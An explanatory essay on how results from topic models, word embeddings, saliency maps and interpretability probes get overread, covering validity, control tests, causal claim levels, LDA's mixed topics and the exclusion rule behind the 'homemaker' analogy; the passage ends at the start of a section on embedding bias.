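# Why results from analysis tools are overread, and why their warnings do not reach later readers

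## What does it mean to overread an analysis tool?

Researchers use analysis tools to find patterns that nobody could find unaided, either in large collections of text or inside artificial intelligence (AI) models. Widely used tools include topic models, word embeddings, saliency maps and probes. Each reduces a very large amount of information to something a person can take in, such as a list of words, a score or a coloured picture. Historians, doctors, journalists and officials who did not help produce the result may then rely on it, and some draw conclusions that the tool cannot support.

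### The four tools

A topic model is a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur in the same documents. A researcher feeds in a collection, such as forty years of a newspaper, and gets back lists of words ("rain, harvest, drought, wheat") with an estimate of how much of each article belongs to each list. Historians, political scientists and literary scholars use these lists, usually after naming them, to survey more text than they could read.

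A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the words that appear near that word in text. They place each word at a point in a space where words with similar neighbours lie close together. Engineers use embeddings in search engines and other language software. Social scientists measure the distances between words and treat them as evidence of which things a society associates with each other.

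A saliency map shows the estimated effect of each part of a single input on a trained model's output. For a chest X-ray, the map is the same X-ray with some regions coloured in. Developers use these maps to look for faults, and a clinician may see one next to a suggested diagnosis.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing it. They collect activations for thousands of texts whose property they already know, such as reviews labeled positive or negative, and get an accuracy score for the probe. Most users are interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work inside, though some developers also use probes to monitor live systems.

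### Overreading and validity

To overread a result is to draw a stronger or broader conclusion from it than the method supports. This can happen even when the tool works and the result is correct. For example, a probe may pick out positive film reviews nine times in ten, but a reader who concludes from this that the model understands films has overread the result.

Psychologists and educational researchers have worked on this problem for much longer than computer scientists have. They use the term validity for the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a measurement. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and two other American associations have jointly published standards for testing since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. In that tradition, researchers validate an interpretation of a test's scores for a purpose, rather than the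 test itself. For example, there may be good evidence for using a mathematics test to place pupils in next year's course but none for using it to judge their teachers.

This definition ties what a score means to what people may do with it. Some measurement theorists dislike that, but the link is useful for analysis tools because nobody can say whether a tool is valid without specifying the use. A topic model can be valid for helping a historian choose which archive boxes to open, but invalid for measuring how much public interest in drought rose between 1970 and 1990. Testing specialists also say that anyone who wants to use scores in a way the developer has not supported must supply the evidence for that use. By that rule, an official who cites a probe result for a new purpose must give readers evidence that the result is valid for that purpose.

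One easy check is a control test, a run of the same method where there is nothing real to find, such as on random labels, an untrained network or evidence from another case. In a famous example from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a type of analysis common at the time. The analysis picked out spots in the fish that predicted the emotional situations. It had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and some appeared significant by chance.

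*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) carries the idea over to neural networks. A researcher runs the method on the trained network and notes the score, then scrambles the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and runs the method again on B scrambled copies. The p-value, roughly the chance of a score this high when there is nothing to find, is

(1 + the number of scrambled copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

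Twenty scrambled copies are therefore enough to get a p-value just under the customary threshold of 0.05. In one such test, sentiment probes on BERT, an older Google language model, beat random guessing at every layer but did not do significantly better than probes on the scrambled copies at any layer. Passing a test like this rules out one kind of error but does not establish what the pattern means.

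### Forms of overreading

The most familiar mistake is inferring cause from correlation. Suppose a topic model shows that a newspaper published more articles on drought and more on migration in the same years. A reader who concludes that the drought coverage prompted the migration coverage has ignored many other explanations, such as a change of editor.

A saliency map shows how much a model's output shifts when parts of one particular input change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call this local sensitivity in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. People can overread the map by treating it as evidence of the model's general behaviour, for example by concluding that a model looks at lungs because the map for one X-ray highlights the lower left lung. The map also depends on the analyst's choices, such as the baseline for comparison. A claim about the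 model in general needs an average over many images and a check that other reasonable choices would have given the same result.

Readers also overread a result when they assume that what holds for one dataset or model holds for all of them. A word embedding learned from news articles describes those articles, which don't represent English as a whole. How far findings about one AI model apply to others is disputed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses the objection that interpretability studies single cases and so need not worry about generalising. The reply is that researchers in the field do seem to want general laws. Chris Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that different networks might learn the same internal parts. If the strongest form of that idea held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of those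 parts. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year. Until the question is settled, a finding about one model should not be assumed to hold for others.

Readers also take estimates for exact figures. In experiments that alter a model's internals, according to Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, researchers typically sample a few thousand inputs and alterations and then report a single score with no margin of error. Imagine a team announcing that a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour, matches the full model in 87% of 500 trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound that Asiaee uses, puts the margin at 95% confidence at

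√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 500)) ≈ 0.06,

or six percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 81% to 93%, and a rival circuit that scored 84% may be just as good. Even that margin assumes that the team settled on 500 trials in advance. If it watched the score and stopped at a good moment, six points is too narrow. The 87% is also tied to the kind of alteration the team sampled: swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 is a mild test and swapping with probability 0.5 a severe one, and Asiaee treats the results as support for different claims.

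Readers also easily mistake labels for the things they name. A historian might call a word list "public health", and a year later a colleague uses the list to plot the rise of public health. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a pattern inside a model that researchers name "honesty" because it goes with honest texts in their sample. If the honest texts were also more formal, the same evidence would support the name "formality". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, see a general habit behind this, in which AI researchers appear to go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument without spelling out what the concept covers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models, warns that weak links between a test's tasks and the ability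 in its name can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and to policy without solid evidence.

### The ladder of claims

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018) illustrates the levels with everyday questions in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Association covers what one can learn by watching, such as what a symptom tells me about a disease. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where one sees x. Intervention covers what happens when somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. This is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when one makes x happen. Counterfactual questions concern a particular past occasion, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. This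 is P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ actually happened and y′ followed. No amount of evidence from a lower level can by itself answer a question from a higher one.

In a hypothetical example, a team wants to know whether anything inside a chat model tracks the user's age. It collects 2,000 English conversations, half of them with children, and trains a probe on the activations at layer 20. The probe correctly sorts 90% of new conversations.

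The team has not yet intervened on the model, so it has evidence only of association. It can claim that the user's age group is decodable from layer 20, but not that the model represents the user's age, and still less that the model acts on it. Children write about homework and spell differently from adults, and the probe may depend only on those differences. The information may also be present in the activations without affecting any answer. Joshi and colleagues set the same limit on what can be concluded from a sentiment probe with 92% accuracy.

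Next the team intervenes on layer 20. It runs 300 questions about alcohol from adults through the model, each time adding the pattern that the probe associates with children. On average the answers become more cautious. A pattern that merely accompanied caution would not have this effect, so the team can now say that altering layer 20 in this way changes how cautious the answers are, for prompts like the ones it tried. It still cannot say that it has found the mechanism by which the model protects children, because the pattern may represent simple vocabulary as well as age, and other parts of the network may also produce the same caution.

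*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a toy network to show how an explanation can miss other routes to the same behaviour. Two internal switches, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either switch is on. Either switch can reproduce the behaviour when the other is disabled, so a researcher who looks at A first can report an explanation that passes its test perfectly but omits B. If the researcher then forces B on while the input is off, the output comes on, which an explanation containing only A cannot predict. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the routes.

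Suppose a fourteen-year-old got a dangerous answer last March, and an investigator asks whether the model would have refused if it had registered the user's age. An average over 300 other prompts does not answer that question. Pearl's method for such questions is to infer from the record what was particular about that occasion, change only the factor in question, and work out what would have happened with the background conditions unchanged. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard experiments on activations carry out only the second of these steps. In their view, most counterfactual claims in interpretability are intervention results described in counterfactual language.

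That may be a little too strict. Pearl places counterfactuals beyond experiments because nobody can take patients who had a drug and see how the same patients would have fared without it. An investigator can come close with a neural network. Asiaee points out that a network has no randomness of its own, so the same input and the same alteration always give the same result. If the developer kept the conversation, the model version and the random draws that picked each word, the investigator can replay the exchange with altered activations and see whether the model refuses. The replay shows only how changing those activations affects that exchange. To say that registering the user's age would have brought a refusal, the investigator also needs grounds for thinking that the alteration changed the model's handling of age and nothing else, which more replays of the same exchange will not provide.

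Joshi and colleagues also tried to count how often published claims are causally stronger than their evidence. A language model, under human oversight, rated the method and wording of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports, often because a paper that had found a circuit described it as "the" circuit. This figure is uncertain. It falls to 47% if habitual phrases are treated as harmless, and seven language models that repeated the exercise agreed only moderately about the wording. The count also ignored any hedges in a paper's discussion section. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

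### From the builder to the audit file

Most people who rely on a result never see the experiment. The person or group that made a tool, metric or evaluation (the builder) publishes it, and researchers apply it and write a paper with an abstract. A press officer may turn the abstract into a press release, which a journalist or policy analyst may turn into a news story or summary. An official or auditor then copies a sentence from the summary into a policy document or audit file. Downstream readers, meaning anyone who uses a result they didn't produce, often have only the previous document to go on.

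Suppose a paper reports that a probe can decode the user's age group from layer 20 of one model, in English, with 90% accuracy, and adds that the team did not establish whether the model normally uses this information. The abstract says the model "encodes user age", the press release says AI knows when it is talking to a child, and an audit file lists age recognition as "present". Nobody has lied, and each version is a tolerable shortening of the one before, but the audit entry now supports a decision about child safety that the probe result does not justify. Shortening is also not the only cause of overstatement. Joshi and colleagues found overstated wording as common in the rest of the papers as in the abstracts, at about 53% in both.

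A caveat states a limit on what a result shows, where it holds or how certain it is, and should prevent overreading. Sometimes nobody wrote one. *Rigor in AI* (2025) distinguishes failing to recognise a limit, which may lead researchers to make unsupported claims, from failing to disclose one, which leaves other people to misread or misuse the result. In other cases the researchers wrote a caveat but someone later left it out, or it reached the reader intact and the reader ignored it.

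An investigator can usually tell these failures apart by comparing the documents. If the paper omits the fact that the team did not test whether the model itself uses the information, more careful press officers would not have helped. If the paper includes that caveat but the audit file does not, the investigator can find the step where it was lost. If the auditor had the caveat in front of them and wrote "present" anyway, adding more caveats may change very little, and the explanation has to come from how people read.

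## Do topic models find the topics of a text?

A topic model that is good enough for choosing what to read may not be good enough for measuring how much a newspaper wrote about drought. If a topic mixes unrelated subjects, a historian who is browsing may lose a few minutes on irrelevant articles, but a chart based on that topic can show a trend in the wrong direction.

### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

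The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, based it on a simplified story of how documents come to exist. The story assumes a fixed number of topics, k. Each topic is a list of the whole vocabulary with a probability next to every word. A document then comes about in three steps:

1. Choose the document's length, N words.
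2. Draw a mixture of topics, such as 70% topic A and 30% topic B, from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one.
3. For each of the N words, draw a topic according to the mixture, then draw a word according to that topic's probabilities.

If θ<sub>dk</sub> is the share of topic k in document d, and β<sub>kw</sub> is the probability of word w in topic k, the chance that any one word of the document is w is

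p(w | d) = Σ<sub>k</sub> θ<sub>dk</sub> β<sub>kw</sub>.

Suppose "water" has a probability of 2% in topic A and 0.1% in topic B. In the document above, its probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 1.4%. The model does not use word order, so shuffling the words in an article makes no difference.

An analyst has only the words and must work backwards to the topics and mixtures that would make those words most probable. One common procedure starts by assigning every word in the collection to a topic at random. It then goes through the words repeatedly, reassigning each one based on the current assignments of all the others. Suppose it reaches the word "bank" in an article where 30 of the other words currently belong to topic A and 10 to topic B. Across the whole collection, "bank" makes up 1% of topic A and 4% of topic B. Leaving out small corrections, the weights are 30 × 0.01 = 0.3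 for A and 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 for B, so the procedure assigns "bank" to B with probability 0.4/0.7, or 57%. After a few hundred passes, the assignments stabilize. By then, words that appear in the same documents have been grouped into the same topics, although the program has no information about what the words mean.

Before fitting a topic model, the analyst removes very common words such as "the" and chooses the number of topics, k. The program returns as many topics as it is told to find. The analyst then usually reads the ten or so most probable words in each topic and gives the topic a name, which is the analyst's interpretation and not part of the model.

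### How a good label can hide a mixed topic

Suppose a historian fits LDA to a regional newspaper, and the model puts drought and rowing in one topic because reports on both mention rivers, water and summer. The topic's top ten words are "water, river, dry, rain, reservoir, farm, level, wheat, summer, ban", so "drought" is an obvious name for it. The names of dozens of rowing clubs and crews are further down the list, each too rare to reach the top ten.

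In 1970 this topic accounts for 2.0% of the newspaper's words, with 1.6 points from drought stories and 0.4 from rowing. In 1990 it accounts for 2.4%, with 0.8 points from drought and 1.6 from rowing. If the topic were labelled "drought", a chart of it would show a rise of a fifth, although coverage of drought fell by half.

In the 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press articles and printed the top fifteen words for four of the topics. The list they named "Education" starts with "school", "students" and "schools", but it also includes "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti". Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy both led Haiti in 1988, so the topic evidently combines schooling with Haitian politics. Anyone who used it to chart interest in education might have mistaken news of a Haitian coup for a surge in that interest.

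### The builders' warnings

Blei and colleagues did not promise that their topics would be topics in the ordinary sense. In a footnote on the fourth page, they explained that they used the word to draw on intuitions about text, and that "we make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness for representing probability distributions over words. Eleven pages later, they wrote that the lists seemed to capture some of the underlying topics in the news articles, and they named the lists "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education" at the head of a figure. Both statements are careful, but the names are more prominent than the caveat.

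Most of the tests in "Latent Dirichlet Allocation" did not require anyone to interpret a topic. In one, the researchers replaced 15,818 word features with 50 topic shares for each article in a set of Reuters news, then trained a classifier to pick out articles on a given subject. The classifier usually became more accurate, and any loss of accuracy was small. This is good evidence for LDA as a way of compressing text, but it would hold even if all 50 topics were gibberish to a human reader.

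Blei was later one of five researchers who tested whether people could make sense of topics. Their paper, *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), compared LDA with an older model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing, and a newer one, the correlated topic model. The researchers fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and measured statistical fit by how well the models predicted held-back articles.

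Paid crowdsourcing workers then did two kinds of task, with eight people on each job. In word intrusion, a worker saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word planted from elsewhere, and had to pick out the intruder. The score, called model precision, is the fraction of workers who succeeded. One topic's top five words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had ranked it among the topic's most probable words.

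In the topic intrusion task, a worker saw an article's title and opening sentences along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the model's leading topics for that article, and the worker had to find the planted fourth. The score is the natural log of the share of the article that the model gave to the planted topic, divided by the share it gave to the topic the worker chose. If those shares are 0.1% and 20%, the score is ln(0.001/0.2), about −5.3. The best possible average is zero, which happens when every worker finds the planted topic.

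The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen text best, but its topics did worst with the human judges. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave each unseen word about 4% more probability, on average, than LDA did. Adding topics also tended to improve the fit but make the word lists less coherent. Chang and colleagues concluded that good statistical fit does not guarantee interpretable topics, and that improving the fit may even make topics less interpretable.

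Chang and colleagues still regarded the results as support for using topics to explore collections. Many lists scored very well, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting". The word test could not have detected the rowing clubs in the drought example, because it used only each topic's top five words. Chang and colleagues had also removed proper nouns to make the tasks easier, which would have taken Manigat and Namphy out of the education list.

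### From browsing to measurement

By then political scientists were adapting the method for measurement. Grimmer (2010) built a modified topic model of US senators' press releases to test a theory about how senators divide their attention among political issues, according to *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (2018). The conclusion depended on treating the share of press releases in each topic as a measure of the attention a senator publicly gave to that issue. Literary scholars took up the method too. Andrew Goldstone and Ted Underwood modelled the back issues of *PMLA*, a leading journal of literary studies, to study how literary scholarship had changed.

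Researchers now commonly use topic models for measurement. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) took a random sample of 50 papers from outside computer science, published between 2019 and 2022, that cited the 2003 paper and applied topic models to text. In 94% of them, researchers used the model to discover categories for people to read. In 64%, they also used the topic shares to classify individual documents, a job social scientists would otherwise give to trained human coders.

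### Topics on a map

It is hard to see what is wrong with a topic because nobody can take in thousands of words and their probabilities at once. Schmidt (2013), in *Words Alone*, avoided this problem by modelling the positions of ships, so that every topic could be plotted on a map. Each voyage in a set of nineteenth-century American logbooks became a document, and each day's latitude and longitude became a word, so a ship docked in Boston for two days produced the same "word" twice. The set contained about 11,000 voyages and 600,000 positions.

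With 25 topics, the model did well, separating several of the main whaling grounds. With nine, it combined Pacific whaling out of Hawaii and the shipping route between the eastern United States and England into one topic. Seven of that topic's ten most frequent positions lay on the Atlantic route and none in the whaling grounds. If Schmidt had labelled the topic from its top ten positions, as is usual, the label might have been "transatlantic shipping". A historian who noticed that whaling voyages scored highly on that topic could then have invented a story connecting the two trades.

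Schmidt found a similar problem over time in 3,500 articles from *PMLA*. One of 125 topics began "grant, state, twain, language, foreign, bs, teachers", which might suggest education and nationalism in the late nineteenth century. Schmidt split the words assigned to it into equal halves, before and after 1959. The earlier half seemed to be about land-grant universities and the later half about Mark Twain. The degree abbreviations "BS" and "BA" ranked third and fourth before 1959, but 115th and 570th afterwards. LDA assumes that a topic's vocabulary stays the same throughout, but this topic's vocabulary changed, so a line chart of it would have shown two subjects as one trend.

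These examples do not show how often topics go wrong. Schmidt chose the Twain topic as one of the worst, used the software's default settings, and acknowledged that ship positions are an extreme test for a method designed for language. But a random dozen of the *PMLA* topics also included some that shifted. One "Italian" topic relied heavily on the British Museum before 1924 and on Dante and Petrarch afterwards. More generally, top words are poor evidence about the rest of a topic. Allen and Murdock point out in *LDA Topic Modeling* that in a 200-topic model of 665 books Charles Darwin read, it typically took 500 to 600 words to account for half of a topic's probability.

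Schmidt also worried about later readers. If a scholar used simple word counts to argue that Atatürk's policies had turned Istanbul from an obscure town into a famous city around 1930, anyone who knew Turkish history could point out that the city had changed its name. With a topic model, only readers who understand the method can make such a correction, so a specialist in the subject may have to take the chart on trust.

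### Is there a right set of topics?

Shadrova (2021), in *Topic models do not model topics*, argues that better settings would not solve the deeper problem, which is that scholars decide what a text is about partly from knowledge that is not in its words. Shadrova's example is the sentence "The King died and then the Queen died". A literary scholar might say that its theme is grief, and a social scientist might say royalty or the history of a particular country. The word counts contain none of these readings for a program to extract. Words that often occur together may share a theme, but nobody has established how reliably they do. People are also good at finding themes in lists of loosely related words.

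Changes in language can also produce false trends. When a new field appears, people try out many terms for the same things before they settle on a few. A model may sort this growing vocabulary into more topics even if the range of subjects has hardly changed. Shadrova names three studies, by Wang and colleagues (2017), Laubichler and colleagues (2019) and Pisarevskaya and colleagues (2020), that reported growing topic diversity over time without discussing this possibility. Shadrova did not rerun them, so the diversification may be real, but topic counts alone cannot show whether it is.

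Another objection is that LDA gives different answers on different runs, because fitting starts from a random point. Shadrova calculates that an analyst choosing among five numbers of topics, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, faces 50,000 possible models and could never compare enough of them. That figure assumes a separate model for each starting word, but the usual procedure starts by assigning all the words to topics at random. The number of possible runs would also matter little if nearly all of them gave the same topics. Shadrova does cite one worrying case, in which adding ten texts to a collection of more than 3,000 German constitutional court decisions greatly changed the topics.

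Hoyle and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs of LDA, as fitted by the popular program MALLET, and of four newer models based on neural networks. They tested the models on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US Congress bills. They ran each model ten times with different settings, matched up the topics from every pair of runs, and calculated a distance that is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common. With 50 topics and a 5,000-word vocabulary, the average distance between word rankings on the bills was 0.28 for LDA and between 0.51 and 0.77 for the neural models.

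This favours the older method and weakens the suggestion that LDA's topics are arbitrary. But in the same test, the average distance between rankings of the documents within each topic was large, at 0.74, even for LDA. Two runs could therefore give a historian much the same list of words but quite different bills as the leading examples. Anyone who wants to measure individual documents needs to check the stability of these rankings too, since it cannot be judged from the word lists. Hoyle and colleagues found that combining the ten runs gave better agreement with human categories than the median single run in 97% of their comparisons. They also looked at 35 papers proposing new neural topic models and found none that had compared models for stability.

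### How often do researchers check?

Even a perfectly stable topic may measure the wrong thing. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, reviewed practice in social science, where researchers commonly use topics as measures. They found that extensive validation was "increasingly rare", or at least that researchers did not report it systematically in their papers and appendices. For later readers the two are much the same, because an unreported check gives them no reason to trust a chart.

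Researchers who do mention validity differ widely in what they count as a check. Among 789 topic-model studies from January 2004 to March 2022 that discussed the validity of their models, 54% relied at least partly on inspecting the model's output, for instance by asking whether the topics looked plausible. Among the studies with a substantive social science question, 77% did so, 32% judged topics against outside knowledge such as events or theory, and 23% calculated error rates against a reference, often texts that people had coded by hand. The 789 studies used 138 distinct procedures, even after near-duplicates were merged, and there was no sign of a standard combination emerging.

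Every study in that sample mentioned validity, so the figures don't measure how many researchers skip validation altogether. The variety of checks may be justified, since a check that suits browsing may be useless for measuring a trend. The heavy reliance on plausibility is more worrying, because the drought, education and transatlantic shipping topics would all have passed a plausibility check.

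### What defenders of topic models say

Few critics object to using topic models to find documents. Schmidt accepts that occasional misfilings are unimportant when a researcher is browsing a large archive, because the researcher can skip the stray documents. Schofield, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *My Very Subjective Human Interpretation*, interviewed 15 people who used topic models to explore text, mostly academics in the humanities and social sciences. The interviewees described a slow cycle of cleaning the data, fitting a model, reading the results and starting again, with knowledge of the subject guiding each decision. This is a sensible way to explore, but the plausibility of the final topics is weak evidence when the model is used for measurement, because the researcher kept adjusting the model until the topics looked plausible.

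Allen and Murdock want to use topic models for more than browsing, and think the word "topic" has misled people. They suggest treating the word lists as contexts of writing. In their model of Thomas Jefferson's letters, one list reads "honor, respect, obedient, humble, servant". An analyst might throw it out as junk, but it was most prominent in the letters he wrote to diplomats as secretary of state. They criticise the habit of discarding awkward lists because it makes the model look tidier to readers than it was. Malaterre and colleagues (2020), for example, discarded 47 of 200 topics in a study of the journal *Philosophy of Science*.

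Their own work on Darwin's reading avoids labels altogether. They and a colleague calculated how far the topic mixture of each book departed from what Darwin had read before, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> log(p<sub>k</sub>/q<sub>k</sub>),

where p is the new book's mixture and q the earlier one. The result is zero if the two are identical and grows as they diverge. Since every topic counts, nobody has to decide what any of them is about. That removes the risk of a misleading name, but someone who calls the number "surprise" still needs evidence that it tracks what a reader would find surprising.

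When a topic model is used to measure a named subject, the defenders' best answer is to test the measure against human judgement. *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025), for example, checked its topics with 1,022 participants and five tasks. In one task, people chose which of four topics best described a comment, so the checks covered how well texts were assigned to topics as well as whether the word lists were coherent. Researchers can also define the subjects they want to measure before fitting the model, by giving it a few keywords for each. In crowdsourced tests for *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020), this generally made the topics match their labels better without making them less coherent.

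Such tests still have to match the claim. To support the drought chart, the historian could have people read a random sample of articles from each decade, without seeing the model's output, and record how much of each article is about drought. If the chart is right, the topic's share should rise and fall with the amount the readers record. If the historian pooled the articles from all the decades, they might find fairly good agreement and still miss the growth of rowing.

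Many social scientists now ask a large language model to classify texts directly. They can define a category in plain words, but the model may apply that definition incorrectly. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) finds the same gap in reporting for this method. In six of the papers it reviews, researchers reported no validation for a total of eight measurement tasks, five of which produced measurements for the paper's main analysis.

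## Did word embeddings show that "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker"?

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported that a word embedding trained on Google News articles completed the analogy in its title with "homemaker". The example became a standard illustration of how AI absorbs sexism from text. The embedding did contain gender stereotypes, but this answer is poor evidence of them, because the procedure that produced it could not return "computer programmer". When other researchers allowed that answer, it ranked first.

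### How an embedding completes an analogy

The embedding came from word2vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Word2vec trains a small neural network to predict a word from the words around it, or the other way round. The weights that the network learns for each word become that word's vector, its list of numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u and v,

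cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Mikolov and colleagues tested embeddings with analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to …". To complete "a is to b as c is to …", the standard method, 3CosAdd, gives every word d in the vocabulary a score,

score(d) = cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c),

and returns the word with the highest one. For the king analogy, it looks for a word that is close to "king" and "woman" but not to "man", and the hoped-for answer is "queen". Most programs also apply a rule that does not appear in the formula: they skip a, b and c, so the answer can never be a word from the question.

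Suppose someone asks which word completes "man is to doctor as woman is to …", and the cosines are these invented numbers.

| Candidate | Cosine with "doctor" | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| nurse | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| physician | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

"Doctor" has the highest score, largely because every word has a cosine of 1 with itself. The program skips it and reports "nurse". Anyone who sees only the finished analogy will assume that "nurse" had the highest score.

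The answer is still somewhat informative. "Physician" is closer to "doctor" than "nurse" is, and "nurse" scores higher only because it is closer to "woman" than to "man". If "nurse" were equally close to both, it would score 0.65 and the program would report "physician". The result therefore supports a claim about "nurse" and "physician", which is much less striking than the usual claim.

The rule makes sense for the questions Mikolov and colleagues had in mind, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to …", which have one right answer and involve four different words. But when the question is about a job that either sex can do, the unbiased answer is arguably the same job, which the rule forbids because it is already in the question.

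### What happens without the rule

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, changed the code so that it could return the query's own words, and put the well-known questions to the same Google News embedding. These are the answers from 3CosAdd:

| Query | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
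| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

Even with the rule, the answer is "nurse" only when the question uses "he" and "she". With "man" and "woman", it is "gynecologist", which may reflect the sex of the patients more than that of the doctors.

Famous successes such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" also depend on the rule. When Nissim and colleagues removed the rule, the accuracy of 3CosAdd on the standard analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. In most of the failures, the program repeated the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The rule is therefore as much a reason to doubt "queen" as to doubt "homemaker".

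Bolukbasi and colleagues also devised their own formula, which looks for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "he" and "she" and ignores pairs that are too far apart. It cannot give "doctor" for both sexes either, because a word does not differ from itself. When Nissim and colleagues varied the distance limit and the vocabulary size, the answer for "man is to doctor as woman is to …" changed between "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" and "gynecologist". The original settings gave "midwife". They excluded "gynecologist", the 51,839th most frequent word, because they limited the vocabulary to the top 50,000.

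Researchers can also find a biased analogy because they are looking for one. Thomas Manzini and colleagues titled a 2019 paper "Black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They had meant to use the embedding to complete "black is to criminal as caucasian is to …", but accidentally swapped "black" and "caucasian". They still found "police" among the top answers and reported it as support for their hypothesis, although they had found the opposite of the analogy in the title. They confirmed the mistake to Nissim and colleagues and corrected it in later versions.

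The later versions also reported several biased words that were not the embedding's top answers. In Nissim and colleagues' closest reconstruction, "servicemen" ranked about 212th on average and "warzone" about 7,172nd. The paper did not make clear which formula it used, so the original ranks may have been different. But with each of three formulas, four of the six analogies in the final version could not reasonably be reproduced even from the top ten answers. By then the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics had shown examples from the second version in the opening speech of its 2019 conference.

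### How the homemaker example spread

According to Nissim and colleagues, the original word2vec paper and several later papers stated the exclusion rule. But they believed that few people in the field, and even fewer outside it, knew about the rule, and the response to an early draft of their paper strengthened that belief. This is their impression rather than a survey result, but it is plausible because common software applied the rule by default.

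Bolukbasi and colleagues also disclosed the rule, but only in Appendix A, where most readers would not see it. They explain there that the closest word is often the query word x, so the definition "explicitly excludes the possibility of returning x itself". Their introduction gives the "homemaker" answer without qualification.

James Zou, one of the five researchers, later retold the story in *Algorithms can be sexist too*, an article for the World Economic Forum. He describes asking the system the question and writes that the answer "came back: 'Homemaker.'" The article explains embeddings clearly for a general audience but leaves out the rule. It also says the group trained the system on Google News, whereas the paper says they downloaded an embedding someone else had trained.

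The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists the research as incident 12. The entry alleges that the system "harmed Women and Minority Groups", but a separate field gives "unclear/unknown" for whether there was harm or a near miss. The only report on file is the 2016 paper. The entry's description covers gender bias in embeddings generally and does not mention the homemaker analogy or the rule. The entry presents a laboratory finding as an incident with victims, but identifies no application that treated anyone badly.

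Critics of the 2016 paper repeated the example too. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) gave the "homemaker" answer without mentioning the rule, although they went on to call such analogies "party tricks".

By January 2025, the example had appeared in a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), titled *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) described the analogy method and the "homemaker" result, and concluded that the stereotype "was clearly present in the training data". The note does not explain the exclusion rule or cite Nissim and colleagues, whose paper had been out for more than five years. Dwyer and colleagues did warn that analogies are only a rough first check, but they also argued that if an embedding gets factual analogies right, its biased ones are unlikely to be due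 to chance. This argument is weakened by the fact that most of the accuracy on factual analogies disappears without the exclusion rule.

### The evidence that embeddings do carry human biases

Nissim and colleagues were still emphatic that word embeddings encode human biases and that the problem deserves the field's full attention. They objected to using analogies to measure those biases.

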